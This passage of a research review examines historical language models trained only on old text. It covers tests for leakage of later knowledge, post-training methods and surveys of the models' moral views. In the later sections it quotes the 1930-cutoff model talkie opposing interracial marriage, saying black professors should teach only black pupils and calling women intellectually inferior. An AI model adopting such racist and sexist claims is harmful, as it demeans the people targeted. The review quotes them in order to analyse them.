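Checking the corpus requires access to it, and talkie's is not public. Outsiders can still test the finished model. One test uses surprisingness, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text. The researcher gives the model a short description of an event and adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that it assigned to each token. Luo and colleagues then divide by the length of the text, so that long and short descriptions are comparable:

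$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

The sum covers only the description and its year, although the model's input also includes an opening question about what it thinks of the event. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms into bits. In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark.

Take "The Suez Canal opens. This took place in 1869.", which is 46 bytes long. Suppose that the negative logarithms for a model with a 1913 cutoff add up to 40. The surprisingness is then

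$$\frac{40}{0.693 \times 46} \approx 1.25 \text{ bits per byte}.$$

"The Berlin Wall falls. This took place in 1989." is 47 bytes long. If its sum is 55, its surprisingness is about 1.69. Both sums are invented. With these sums, the model gave each character an average chance of about 42% in the first text and about 31% in the second.

Levine and colleagues applied this measure to talkie using nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", and averaged the results by decade. Surprisingness rises after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. They present the curve as an early attempt to measure how well a model anticipates the future. Events of the 1930s would reasonably be less surprising to talkie than those of the 1960s, since many of the people and conflicts were already in the news by 1930. But talkie was also trained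 on some text about the New Deal, the Second World War and its aftermath. This leakage would flatten the curve over the same years, so the curve can't separate its effect from that of foresight.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on events from Wikipedia. All the historical models they compared gave events after their cutoffs higher surprise scores than earlier events, by a factor of 1.19 to 1.42. They also plotted the scores by decade for selected models. The historical models' curves begin to rise around their cutoffs, while the curve for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, stays roughly flat across the three centuries. Llama's scores are also 1.42 times as high after its own cutoff in 2023 as before it, but that figure is based on only 38 later events.

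The factor can't be used to rank models by how well they exclude later knowledge. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest factor, 1.19, probably because it predicts text about all events poorly. Its score for events *before* its cutoff is 1.65 bits per byte, slightly higher than the talkie base model's score for events *after* its own. Post-training can also change both scores without changing their ratio. One of TypewriterLM's two chat versions scores about 58% higher than the base model on both earlier and later events.

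An experiment by Liu shows most clearly what affects such a curve. Liu tested Lüshi-1840 on the annals in the *Draft History of Qing*, which narrate events from 1645 to 1911 year by year. Scholars compiled the work between 1914 and 1927, and it was not in the training corpus. Some years are harder than others for any model to predict, so Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal by that of a modern model on the same passages. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Four modern models compared in the same way gave figures between 0.99 and 1.01.

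Liu then trained smaller models that differed only in their corpus. One was trained on the same text as Lüshi-1840, and another on that text plus court records of the later reigns and some later books, which made the training file 2.7% longer. The added text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' curves separated only from the 1820s, when the added records begin. So missing sources do affect the measure, in the decades those sources cover.

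Surprisal is a poor way to date a model, though. Lüshi-1840's curve starts to climb nearer 1820 than 1840, because officials did not compile the court records for the reign of 1821–1850 until 1856, after the cutoff. A different model, which started from modern Chinese and has no known cutoff, produced a curve of similar shape. Surprisal also depends on style. On the post-1840 passages, it was 17% higher for a model trained only on books from before the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, than for Lüshi-1840. Neither model was trained on text about those years, but Lüshi-1840 had learned how Qing officials wrote.

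None of Liu's tests would have detected the leftover modern notes and late books either. Only one detected even the much heavier contamination in the failed first model. When Liu typed in the reign names in order, ending with the one current in 1840, that model's most probable next character was the first character of the next reign's name. In Lüshi-1840, the same character ranked 203rd.

### Asking about events directly

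Luo and colleagues' recall test also covers events from after a model's cutoff. They collected 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's century timelines and called the set HISTORY-EVENT. They removed events whose descriptions contain a year, which left 2,148, and kept the 1,744 that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, could date and explain.

Gemini also marked the answers. Under the strict rule, an answer must give the right year and a correct detail that isn't in the question, while under the relaxed rule it needs only the detail. A correct answer about a later event suggests that later text leaked into the training data. The table also gives the ratio from the surprisingness test.

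| Model | Cutoff | Surprisingness, after ÷ before | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events recalled, strict | Later events recalled, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.19 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.35 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900, chat | 1900 | 1.42 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
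| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.30 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, chat (small tuning set) | 1913 | 1.30 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, chat (large tuning set) | 1913 | 1.32 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie, base | 1930 | 1.41 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat | 1930 | 1.42 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The results in the leakage columns are less convincing alongside those in the recall columns. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of later events, but it also failed to date and explain any event from before 1875. It could therefore have scored zero for leakage even if its training data had included an encyclopedia from 1990.

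The leakage rate the test measures is roughly $s \times r$, where $s$ is the share of later events that leaked into the corpus and $r$ is the chance that the model can recall an event it has read about. If $r$ is zero, the measured rate is zero whatever $s$ is. Recall of earlier events gives an estimate of $r$, so under the relaxed rule $s$ would be about 0.6 ÷ 20.3, or 3%, for TypewriterLM with the large tuning set, and 0.9 ÷ 53.3, or 1.7%, for talkie's chat version.

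These estimates are fragile because they rest on about seven later events for TypewriterLM and nine for talkie, and because the relaxed rule can reward a lucky elaboration of the question. They are also probably too low, since a model will recall an event from one stray volume less often than an event that thousands of books describe. Although TypewriterLM has the lower raw leakage figure, the estimates give no reason to rank it as cleaner than talkie.

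The test also misses known leaks. Talkie's chat version has a strict leakage rate of zero, but in a previous run it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933 and gave details. A leaked fact may appear in one sample but not the next.

Talkie's relaxed leakage tripled between the base model and the chat version. Post-training may have made the model better at retrieving what was already in its weights, as the even larger jump in its recall of earlier events suggests. The scores would also fit if the modern model that helped train Talkie had supplied new facts.

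### Four ways to teach conversation

Post-training examples normally come from present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues argue that removing modern facts from these examples isn't enough, because their wording and ways of reasoning are modern too. The four best-described post-training methods differ in how much they rely on a modern model.

Levine and colleagues took their first examples for Talkie from etiquette manuals and other period reference books. Entries in these books convert easily into questions and answers, so at this stage the answers were still old text.

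They then used preference optimisation. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, answering a factual question or keeping up a conversation. Talkie wrote answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and training made the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. On prompts held back from training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie and trained talkie on the better ones.

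The middle step brings Claude's preferences into talkie's training, even if none of Claude's sentences end up in talkie's answers. The earlier 7-billion-weight version came out of this step writing in listicles, the numbered lists of web journalism, though nobody had asked for them. Opinions could shift in the same way. If Claude tends to rate a balanced reply as more responsive than a blunt defence of empire, balanced replies will become more common, even though Claude was asked only to rate how well talkie followed instructions. The last step goes further, because a modern model's side of the conversation becomes part of the training material. Levine and colleagues write that feedback from an AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and they hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges.

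**TypewriterLM.** Luo and colleagues restricted the vocabulary of the answers. They built each answer $y$ from a passage $p$ in a document from before 1913, and a program accepted it only if

$$\text{every word of } y \in V(p) \cup A,$$

where $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage and $A$ a short list of grammatical words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any number in the answer also had to occur in the passage. The program made small allowances for word endings, hyphens and scanning errors. So an answer built from a passage on steam pumps could mention electricity only if the passage did.

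For a first set of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, a language model ranked the candidate answers by quality, and Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each of the best ones. People checked the questions for later knowledge. Luo and colleagues added 30 longer dialogues, half of them from texts such as catechisms and the works of Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from parliamentary debates of 1853–1864, with the replies taken word for word from the speeches.

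To get a larger set, they trained the base model on the 1,000 pairs in reverse, to write a question for a given answer. The model then wrote questions for many more answers, and another automated judge kept 287,860 coherent pairs. The historical model wrote all the new questions in this set, but it had learned how from Claude's 1,000 examples.

This is the strictest recipe anyone has documented in detail, and it seems to reduce quality. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to 376 suitable prompts and preferred those from the better TypewriterLM chat version to GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time. Luo and colleagues call that competitive, but TypewriterLM has more than twice as many weights.

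A restricted vocabulary also allows an answer to change the opinion in its source passage. From a passage arguing that "women are not fit to vote", a program could build the answer "women are fit to vote" without adding a word. Answers that follow their passages closely will not usually do this, but the rule does not forbid it. A modern judge also still influences which passages become training examples.

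Hla's GPT-1900 took the opposite approach. According to Luo and colleagues, modern language models freely composed its example answers, so the answers' wording, structure and judgement can all be modern.

One version was also tuned to avoid opinions. According to its Hugging Face page, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* was tuned on 32,489 conversations without strong opinions, political positions or "period-inappropriate moral judgments", which presumably means judgements out of place in 1900. The filter makes sense because this version serves as the basis for models that reason about physics. Before tuning, it also received extra training on physics texts from up to 1905, five years past the date in its name. If it gave a mild answer about votes for women, that would be better evidence of Hla's filter than of opinions in 1900.

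The Zurich group behind Ranke-4B has the most ambitious aim. It wants to build a chatbot without altering the moral judgements the model acquired in pretraining, an approach Göttlich and colleagues call "uncontaminated bootstrapping". In their account of their Zurich workshop, they write that they pretrain and fine-tune the models only on texts available before each cutoff.

How they do this is less clear. In iamwil's *Trained LLMs exclusively on pre-1913 texts*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader who read the project's notes summed up the method as "Basically using GPT-5 and being careful". This fits the earlier description if GPT-5 only selected or arranged old text, but not if it wrote the answers. Nobody outside the group can tell which it did while the models and their training data remain unreleased.

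Another reader in the same discussion worried that text written by one model can pass on that model's traits to another even when the text never mentions them. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, this happened only when the two models had the same or very similar starting weights. A historical model trained from scratch doesn't share starting weights with GPT-5 or Claude, so it is more likely to pick up their traits through ordinary imitation of what they write or prefer.

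### Why leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts

Luo and colleagues concede that their tests may miss leaked social values from after 1913. They say these are difficult to detect because someone has to elicit specific responses and then judge them. Leakage has several causes, and better filtering would remove only some of them.

If a model with a 1913 cutoff dates the Civil Rights Act to 1964, that one answer proves that later knowledge has leaked in. Leaked values are harder to detect because moral positions seldom have a first date. John Stuart Mill argued for the equality of the sexes in *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, and many authors attacked empire, the death penalty and the treatment of animals long before 1913. An answer from TypewriterLM in favor of votes for women may come from Mill, a suffrage pamphlet, a misdated volume from the 1970s or the preferences of the model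 that ranked its tuning examples, and it may look the same in all four cases.

Leakage changes how often a model takes a position. Suppose a perfectly clean model would condemn working wives in 70 answers out of 100, and a slightly contaminated one in 60. A researcher cannot detect the contamination from any single answer, and has no perfectly clean model for comparison. A survey from the period would help, but there are no opinion polls for dates like 1875 or 1913.

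Judging the answers is a further problem. Marking thousands of open-ended answers by hand is slow, so researchers use modern models as judges. This works fairly well for checking a year against Wikipedia, but it is riskier for deciding whether an opinion belongs to 1913. Underwood and colleagues found that a fine-tuned modern model's imitation of period prose could fool an automated judge, though human readers could still tell it from authentic period prose.

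Later facts may also tend to leak in through pretraining, and later values through post-training. A few misdated volumes can teach a model that a law passed in 1964, but they are presumably too small a share of 54 billion tokens to change its general attitude towards women or empire. Post-training is small by comparison, but it directly affects how the model replies when asked for its view. If this is right, a model with a few modern texts in its corpus and strictly controlled post-training would be a better guide to old opinions than one with a clean corpus and post-training data written by a modern chatbot.

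Researchers can test whether post-training introduced later values by giving the same unfinished moral statements to a base model and its chat version. Both have the same pretraining, so a consistent difference in the positions expressed in their completions suggests an effect of post-training. The comparison can't detect later text that leaked into the corpus, because both versions were trained on it.

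## What moral and social views do the models express?

The answers researchers have published from talkie express views a reader might expect in English prose from before 1931. They defend the death penalty and the spanking of children, and predict that interracial marriages will fail. There is much less evidence about the other historical models. For all of these models, makers and critics mostly publish single answers chosen because they are striking, so it is unclear how often a model would repeat them.

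Yakura and colleagues appear to have made the fullest attempt at systematic measurement. They asked talkie and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, twelve moral questions. They needed fixed answers for an experiment in which living people guessed what a model would say, and this purpose affected which questions they asked and which answers they kept.

### How the twelve questions were chosen

Yakura and colleagues started with about 420 survey wordings. Some came from a list of repeated survey questions that the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert compiled for their research on perceived moral decline. The rest were Gallup questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. The paper calls these the Gallup World Poll, but that is a separate survey that began in 2005. Most questions on the psychologists' list ask whether some behaviour is more common than it was ten years ago. A model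 can't answer that, so the researchers drew mainly on Gallup.

Yakura and colleagues drew a second pool of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. The survey was too large to read through, so they ranked its questions by how much the share of people agreeing had changed between the first and the latest time each was asked. They then ranked the subject categories by median change and took the question with the largest change from each, which gave 44 candidates. This procedure favours subjects on which Americans have changed their minds, so a model of 1930 and a modern one will look further apart on these questions than on moral questions in general. The researchers acknowledge that the set is not a neutral sample.

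Yakura and colleagues then removed questions that a model with a 1930 cutoff could not sensibly answer. They recast a 1954 question about a Supreme Court decision of that year as one about teaching children of different races in the same schools, a practice people argued about long before 1930, but it did not make the final twelve. They also kept only questions that asked for an evaluation. This ruled out "Do you think cigarette smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer?", which is about a fact, and a question about whether government lotteries would encourage gambling, which asks for a prediction.

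The wording also could not contain a moral term, because the judgement had to come from the model. Gallup's 1969 question asked whether it was wrong for a man and a woman to have relations before marriage, so the version for the models names only the act. Readers in 1930 and today also had to understand what the question was about. A 1936 question mentioned "the birth control movement", which few people would now recognise, so the replacement refers to married couples using "means to limit the number of their children".

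Two of the researchers rated each remaining question for moral content and for whether it would have made sense before 1930. This left 41, from which the team picked eight Gallup questions and four from the General Social Survey, without giving a rule for the choice. The team states that old poll results played no part in the selection, although the ranking of the General Social Survey questions depended on them.

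### From a poll question to a model's answer

In 1936, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of "a married woman earning money in business or industry" if her husband could support her. Yakura and colleagues turned each question like this into an unfinished sentence. Their rule for the Gallup questions was to keep the act described, add no new vocabulary and stop just before the judgement.

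The researchers wrote two to five drafts of each question and tested them on talkie at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. The question about a married woman was hard to word. One draft had a gerund (a verb form ending in "-ing" that acts as a noun) as the subject of the sentence, and talkie continued it with a verb instead of a judgement under every prompt they tried. In the version they kept, a married woman is "taking a paying job" when her husband "can already support the household".

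This wording differs slightly from Gallup's question. It adds "paying job", "household" and "already", despite the rule. It also drops "business or industry", so it now covers a schoolteacher or a cook as well, and "already" suggests that the family doesn't need the money. These small changes could account for some of any difference between talkie's answer and the 1936 poll.

It was harder to get a reason from talkie than a verdict. When the sentence continued with "because", talkie tended to restate its verdict as the reason. When the researchers told it to avoid circular reasoning, its answers were still circular and included words from the instruction. So they first asked for a one-word judgement. In a second prompt, they put that word into the sentence, added "The reason is that" and asked for at most twelve words.

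The model gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason cannot influence the verdict. The one-word format also makes the verdicts blunt. An essayist of 1925 might have approved of a childless wife having a job but objected to a young mother having one, and a single word cannot express that distinction.

Yakura and colleagues ran each question 25 times at temperature 1, at which the model picks tokens according to their probabilities, and once at temperature 0 as a reproducible reference point. The reasons almost never repeated, so they looked for the most common verdict. They then read the completions and chose one per question as the reference answer. It had to be coherent and give a reason that was neither empty nor circular. Among answers that met this standard, they favored those that matched the majority verdict, that a present-day reader would understand and that a participant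 might be able to guess. They did not edit the answers, but because they chose clear ones, talkie's typical reason may well be more muddled than the printed examples.

Twenty-five draws are enough to find a strong majority but not a weak one. Suppose that talkie would condemn the working wife in 60% of all possible draws and excuse her in the other 40%. The chance that most of the 25 draws excuse her is

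$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{25}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{25-k}\approx 0.15.$$

If the true share is 70%, the chance falls to about 2%. The paper reports that answers on euthanasia and physical discipline were divided, but it doesn't give the split for each question, so a reader can't tell whether the majority on each of the other ten was nearly unanimous or narrow.

GPT-5.5 needed different treatment because it often declined to take a side. In 94 of its 300 first draws, its one-word verdict described the question rather than the act. The researchers then restricted it to two options. They report that the two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions, but GPT-5.5 was forced to choose some of those sides. A modern chatbot might usually respond to such questions by saying that people disagree.

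It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the reference answers. According to the appendix's account of how the researchers obtained them, the historical model "has no instruction tuning", which would make it the base model. Another part describes the talkie that participants talked with as instruction-tuned, which would make it the chat version. Perhaps the researchers used the base model for the fixed answers and the chat version for conversation. The instructions that leaked into the answers are consistent with a base model. The difference matters because Levine and colleagues used Claude to train the chat version.

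Talkie's answer to the question about the married woman is unpublished, although the question is the best documented in this small field. The appendix quotes three of talkie's other reference answers. Readers can't work out which side talkie took, because the paper doesn't list the ten questions on which the models disagreed.

### The answers, topic by topic

The table groups the twelve questions by subject and gives talkie's verdict where the appendix quotes one.

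| Topic | Questions | Talkie's quoted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Women's work and standing | Married women's paid work | – |
| | Women in high political office | – |
| Race | Marriage between people of different races | "unsuccessful" |
| Punishment | Death penalty for murder | "justifiable" |
| | Spanking a child who misbehaves | "justifiable" |
| Sex and reproduction | Contraception | – |
| | Abortion | – |
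| | Sex before marriage | – |
| | Same-sex relations | – |
| | Employing an openly homosexual teacher | – |
| Other | Euthanasia | – |
| | Police permits for buying a gun | – |
| Religion | None | – |
| Empire | None | – |

In talkie's answers, the reasons given for the death penalty and for spanking differ. The death penalty is defended as what murderers deserve, because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". Spanking is defended by its effect on the child, because "it prevents him from doing worse". But spanking is one of the two questions on which the answers split, so this quotation represents only one of the positions that talkie's training text supports.

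Talkie rejected interracial marriage because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Its verdict, "unsuccessful", is odd for a moral survey because it predicts how the marriage will turn out, and Yakura and colleagues had screened out poll questions that asked for predictions. The disapproval is still obvious. One participant, asked to guess talkie's view, wrote that such a marriage "is bad because of tainted bloodline". The participant guessed the disapproval correctly but not the reason, which was discord between husband and wife. The arguments are worth collecting because a count of verdicts would treat these two views as the same opinion.

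The other published evidence on race is a screenshot in *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026), a critique by three doctoral students working on AI and historical archives. They asked talkie's chat version, "would you let a black professor teach your child?" The reply was that it would not, because "the association would be injurious to him", and that black professors "should be confined to black pupils". The screenshot at least shows the prompt, so anyone can repeat it. However, they do not report how often talkie gives this answer, and they chose it to illustrate a complaint about the project.

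Both answers oppose mixing, and they come from different prompts, so together they are better evidence than either alone. But they may not represent the full range of talkie's answers on race. Participants in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues could also talk to it freely. Some asked whether men and women, or all races, were equal, and participants often pointed out that talkie's answers supported equality in the abstract but included judgments of particular groups that contradicted it. Many authors before 1931 contradicted themselves in the same way. Asking only about the principle would make the model seem much more liberal than asking about marriages and schools.

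Polay and colleagues quote an output from talkie that describes a woman as "inferior to a man intellectually". They do not give the prompt, which makes the quotation much less useful than the one about the professor. A user might have asked for talkie's own view or for the usual case against women's suffrage, and the quotation would mean something different in each case. They worry that someone who reads the sentence without historical framing may think everybody believed it in 1930.

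After the release, talkie's makers added a filter to the public chat page. A separate modern model checks what users type and what talkie replies, and covers doubtful text with a warning and a "Show it anyway" button. The filter doesn't change talkie's weights, so talkie still expresses the same opinions behind the warning. According to Polay and colleagues, the makers did not want to restrain the answers with further post-training, which they described as putting "their thumb on the scale". Critics reply that the choice of training text had already biased the answers. For measuring expressed values, filtering the output is better than retraining, because researchers can switch off the filter and see the original answers.

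Five of the twelve questions concern sex and reproduction, and the appendix quotes none of the reference answers. If the two models disagreed on ten questions, they agreed on only two, so they must have disagreed on at least three of these five. Presumably talkie gave the condemning answers, though the paper does not report this.

One draft prompt on this topic began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", and talkie completed it as a statement about childbirth. The researchers had to add "deliberately" to get a completion about abortion. Without that change, a survey could have recorded approval of childbirth as support for abortion rights. Such errors are hard to spot from verdicts alone, which is another reason to ask the model to explain its answers.

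Nobody seems to have measured views on religion or empire in the same way. A Gallup question about churchgoing failed the screening because it asked what respondents had done in the past seven days rather than whether going to church was good. Participants asked talkie about religion in conversation, but the paper does not report talkie's replies.

A comment in *On what data is it trained?*, a Hacker News discussion, quotes publicity for Ranke-4B that invites readers to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913" about peace, progress, gender roles or empire. In the example that follows, the model with the 1913 cutoff is asked about the gravest dangers to peace, and its answer is tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany. This period judgement about foreign affairs illustrates the model's lack of hindsight well, but it reveals little about its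 moral views.

The same commenter objects that text "up to 1913" could include everything from Homer onwards, so it is unclear why the answers should represent 1913 in particular. A milder form of this worry applies to TypewriterLM, because its corpus is mostly from the nineteenth century. Göttlich and colleagues write that models trained this way "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments". This may well be true, but their account of the Zurich workshop includes no measurement of it, and a handful of sample answers could not establish reliability.

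### Do the answers match old opinion polls?

Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's majority verdicts with the oldest available poll results for the eight Gallup questions. They had fixed the reference answers beforehand, so they could not pick the ones that matched. Talkie's verdict matched the majority of respondents on five of the eight questions. They also report the result without abortion, five of seven, because the 1962 poll asked about one specific case and the sentence given to talkie was general.

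These results are only slightly better than guessing. Choosing "approve" or "disapprove" at random would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time, and at least five of seven 23% of the time. The comparison also ignores the size of the majority, so a poll that split 52 to 48 counts as much as one that split 90 to 10, although a model could reasonably give either answer to the closer one.

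The published totals don't show that talkie matched the polls more often than GPT-5.5 did. Talkie matched the poll on five of the eight Gallup questions, and the two models agreed on two questions. If both of those were among talkie's five matches, GPT-5.5 would have matched them too, along with the three that talkie missed, because it took the other side on those. It would then also have scored five out of eight. If both were among the three that talkie missed, GPT-5.5 could have matched as few as one. The researchers could settle this by publishing the results for each question in a table of twelve rows.

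Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because all the polls are later than talkie's training text. Gallup's questions begin in 1935, and some of those in the pool date from the 1950s and 1960s. The gap matters even for the question about married women, which is among the closest in time. The worst years of the Great Depression came between talkie's cutoff and the 1936 poll, and many people in those years thought that a wife with a job was taking it from a man who needed it. Respondents in 1936 may have been harsher on working wives than Americans had been in 1928, so a more lenient answer from talkie could still be accurate for its own period.

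The later a poll was taken, the more its value as a check on a model depends on which answer most respondents gave. Gallup asked about sex before marriage in 1969, after attitudes had been loosening for some time. If most respondents still disapproved then, most people in 1930 almost certainly did too, which gives some support to a disapproving answer from talkie. If most had approved, we could infer almost nothing about 1930 from the poll, and it would be wrong to count a disapproving answer as a miss. This reasoning works only for opinions that moved steadily one way. American support for the death penalty fell until the mid-1960s and then rose again, so a late poll on that subject is a poor guide to earlier opinion, whichever answer the majority gave.

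Polls also survey adults, most of whom never published anything, whereas talkie was trained on print, so the two could differ even if both dated from 1930. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the polls as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test of how well it matches the opinion of its own era.

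## How strongly does the training text fix those views?

The views talkie expresses could come from post-training or from the wording of the questions, so even a perfect match with old polls would not show that they come from its training text. A view that does come from the text might still disappear after a little more training.

Training text can "fix" a view in two senses. It can determine the model's default answer, the one it gives when nobody has tried to steer it, or it can make that answer hard to shift with a leading prompt, a good argument or further training. A model's opinion of divorce might come entirely from Victorian novels and still change after a few hundred new examples. The available evidence points towards something like this, although most of it comes from modern models.

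### Where a default answer comes from

Several things could lead a historical model to answer that a married woman should not take a paying job. Its pretraining text may contain more attacks on working wives than defences of them. Opinion may have softened by the cutoff year, but after most of the text was written. Post-training may have made conventional replies more likely. The prompt may resemble the opening of a sermon, which makes more sermon the most probable continuation. The researcher may also have set the program to print only the model's most probable answer, which hides any opposing answers.

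Several of these causes can act at once, and a single answer looks the same whichever of them produced it.

### How a mixture of dates affects the answer

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of mixing old and recent text. A corpus covers three successive periods, and support for some view falls from each period to the next.

| Period | Share of the text | Passages endorsing the view | Contribution to the total |
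|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 80% | 16.0% |
| Middle | 35% | 60% | 21.0% |
| Late | 45% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | – | 50.5% |

If the model reproduces these frequencies, and the prompt gives no hint of a date, the share of its answers that endorse the view is

$$0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.35 \times 0.60 + 0.45 \times 0.30 = 0.505.$$

The model's answers split about 50 to 50, more evenly than opinion did in any of the three periods. Writers in the latest period reject the view by 70 to 30, so a researcher who took the model's answers as the opinion of its cutoff year would overstate support by about 20 points.

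At temperature 0 the error gets worse. If the model only has to choose between "right" and "wrong", it will pick "right" every time, even though support is only 50.5%. A small change in the training text could reverse that answer. If the late period supplied 47% of the text instead of 45%, and the other two shrank in proportion, support would be 49.8% and the model would pick "wrong" every time. Two builders could get opposite answers on every run because one had found a few more late newspapers.

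When more than two words are possible, the most probable word may not express the majority opinion. Suppose 40% of answers endorse a view, all with the word "proper", while the other 60% reject it, split equally among "wrong", "improper" and "sinful". "Proper" is then the most probable word, at 40% against 20% for each of the others, so a model at temperature 0 will print the minority opinion.

Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by counting verdicts, but they still reduced each question to a single reference answer. Participants who had to predict talkie's answer on spanking could score well only by guessing approval, although its sampled answers to that question were divided.

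Training corpora differ in how their text is spread over time. TypewriterLM's text is mostly from the nineteenth century, so its answers probably lean towards opinions from well before its 1913 cutoff. Talkie may lean towards the later part of its range. Underwood and colleagues expect its corpus to contain more text from the years nearer 1930, and they found that Talkie's output tends to sound more modern than a randomly chosen nineteenth-century passage. If the two models disagreed about divorce, the 17 years between their cutoffs would explain only part of the difference.

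Putting a date in the prompt helps only if the model has learned to tell the decades in its corpus apart, and Underwood and colleagues point out that training on pre-1931 text doesn't guarantee this. When they asked talkie for the style of a particular decade, it did only modestly well. Asking for the opinion of 1850 may therefore bring the answer closer to the views of that year without matching them.

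### Comparisons that would separate the causes

To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers need pairs of models, or pairs of runs, that differ in one respect.

| Comparison | What it would show | Published for moral views? |
|---|---|---|
| A historical model and its modern twin | Effect of old text as a whole, at equal size and computing | None known |
| One recipe with several cutoffs | Effect of each added period | None known |
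| A base model and its chat version | Effect of post-training | None known |
| One model with varied prompts and repeated draws | Effect of wording and chance | Partly, for talkie |

The finding that talkie and GPT-5.5 take opposite sides on ten of twelve moral questions does not fill any of these gaps, because the models differ in size, style and post-training as well as in the date of their text. For instance, GPT-5.5's answers to each question converged on a single verdict word, possibly because of its post-training. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that "no available model differs from the historically-bounded one in its cutoff alone".

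Talkie's modern twin would be a much better match, and they name it as the next comparison to make. So far Levine and colleagues have reported only capability tests for the pair. A first comparison of values would take little work, since the twin is part of the talkie release and asking twelve questions 25 times each would produce only 300 short answers per model. A difference between the two models would not prove that the date was responsible, because their corpora also differ in other ways. Agreement would be easier to interpret. If both base models defended the death penalty equally often, there would be little reason to call that answer a view from 1930.

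A series of models with staggered cutoffs would give better evidence about dates. Yakura and colleagues imagine a "century ladder" with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, and consider it the one design that separates the cutoff from a model's other properties. In the invented example, a model that stopped after the early period would endorse the view 80% of the time. One that stopped after the middle period would endorse it 67% of the time, because the first two periods contribute 16 + 21 = 37 points of support and make up 55% of the full corpus (37/55 ≈ 67%). The last model would endorse it 50.5% of the time. Support in the text falls by 50 points, from 80% to 30%, but support in the models' answers falls by only about 30, because each new model is still trained on all the older text.

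A researcher who knows how much text each period supplied can correct for this by subtraction:

$$\frac{0.505 - 0.55 \times 0.673}{0.45} \approx 0.30,$$

which recovers the opinion of the late writers. The correction magnifies chance variation, though. With 100 draws from each model, the standard error of the result would be about 12 points, and it would take some 1,600 draws from each to bring it down to 3. The method also assumes that a model's answers follow the frequencies in its text, which nobody has checked for moral views.

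Ranke-4B and TiMaGPT are both suitable families of models. Ranke-4B has five cutoffs, but the workshop account by Göttlich and colleagues does not compare moral judgements across them. TiMaGPT, described by Kocur, has twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Its makers trained each one from scratch on news and old versions of Wikipedia pages to test forecasts. These models are much too recent to count as historical, but opinion on same-sex marriage moved quickly in those years, so they might be useful for trying the method.

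The closest published work, *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), fine-tunes modern models on books from successive decades and records whom they put in various social roles. The figures below are for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

| Decade of the books | Homemaker is a woman | Nurse is a woman | Chief executive is a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 50% | 74% | 60% |
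| 1960s | 40% | 84% | 50% |
| 1970s | 34% | 78% | 62% |

The homemaker answers move steadily in the expected direction. The other two go up and down, and with only three decades to compare, it is hard to tell a trend from chance. All these models also share the same modern pretraining, so the results show how far a set of books can shift a modern model's answers, not what the books would produce alone.

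Looser comparisons can mislead, as Liu found when testing Lüshi-1840 on the annals of the Qing dynasty. Relative to a modern model, later events were 9% harder to predict even for a model whose training collection included the annals. Without that check, a rise of this size might have been mistaken for the effect of a cutoff. To avoid this problem, Liu trained small models that differed only in their corpus. The same method would work for values. For example, someone could train two small models, one with an extra twenty years of text, and ask both about divorce.

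TypewriterLM is the most convenient case for studying the effects of post-training, because Luo and colleagues released the base model and two chat versions made from it. To keep the chat versions close to the base model's language, they trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. Whether the moral judgements also stayed close is an open question, which anyone with the weights could test.

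### What prompts and arguments can change

An argument, like any other prompt, does not change a model's weights. If a user argues with talkie about racial equality, its replies may well end up agreeing with the user, but the next user's conversation starts from the same default.

How easily the answers change within a conversation is unknown. Yakura and colleagues do not report whether talkie's position changed when participants challenged it. The conversations were also short. In the last one, participants using the historical model wrote an average of between two and three messages.

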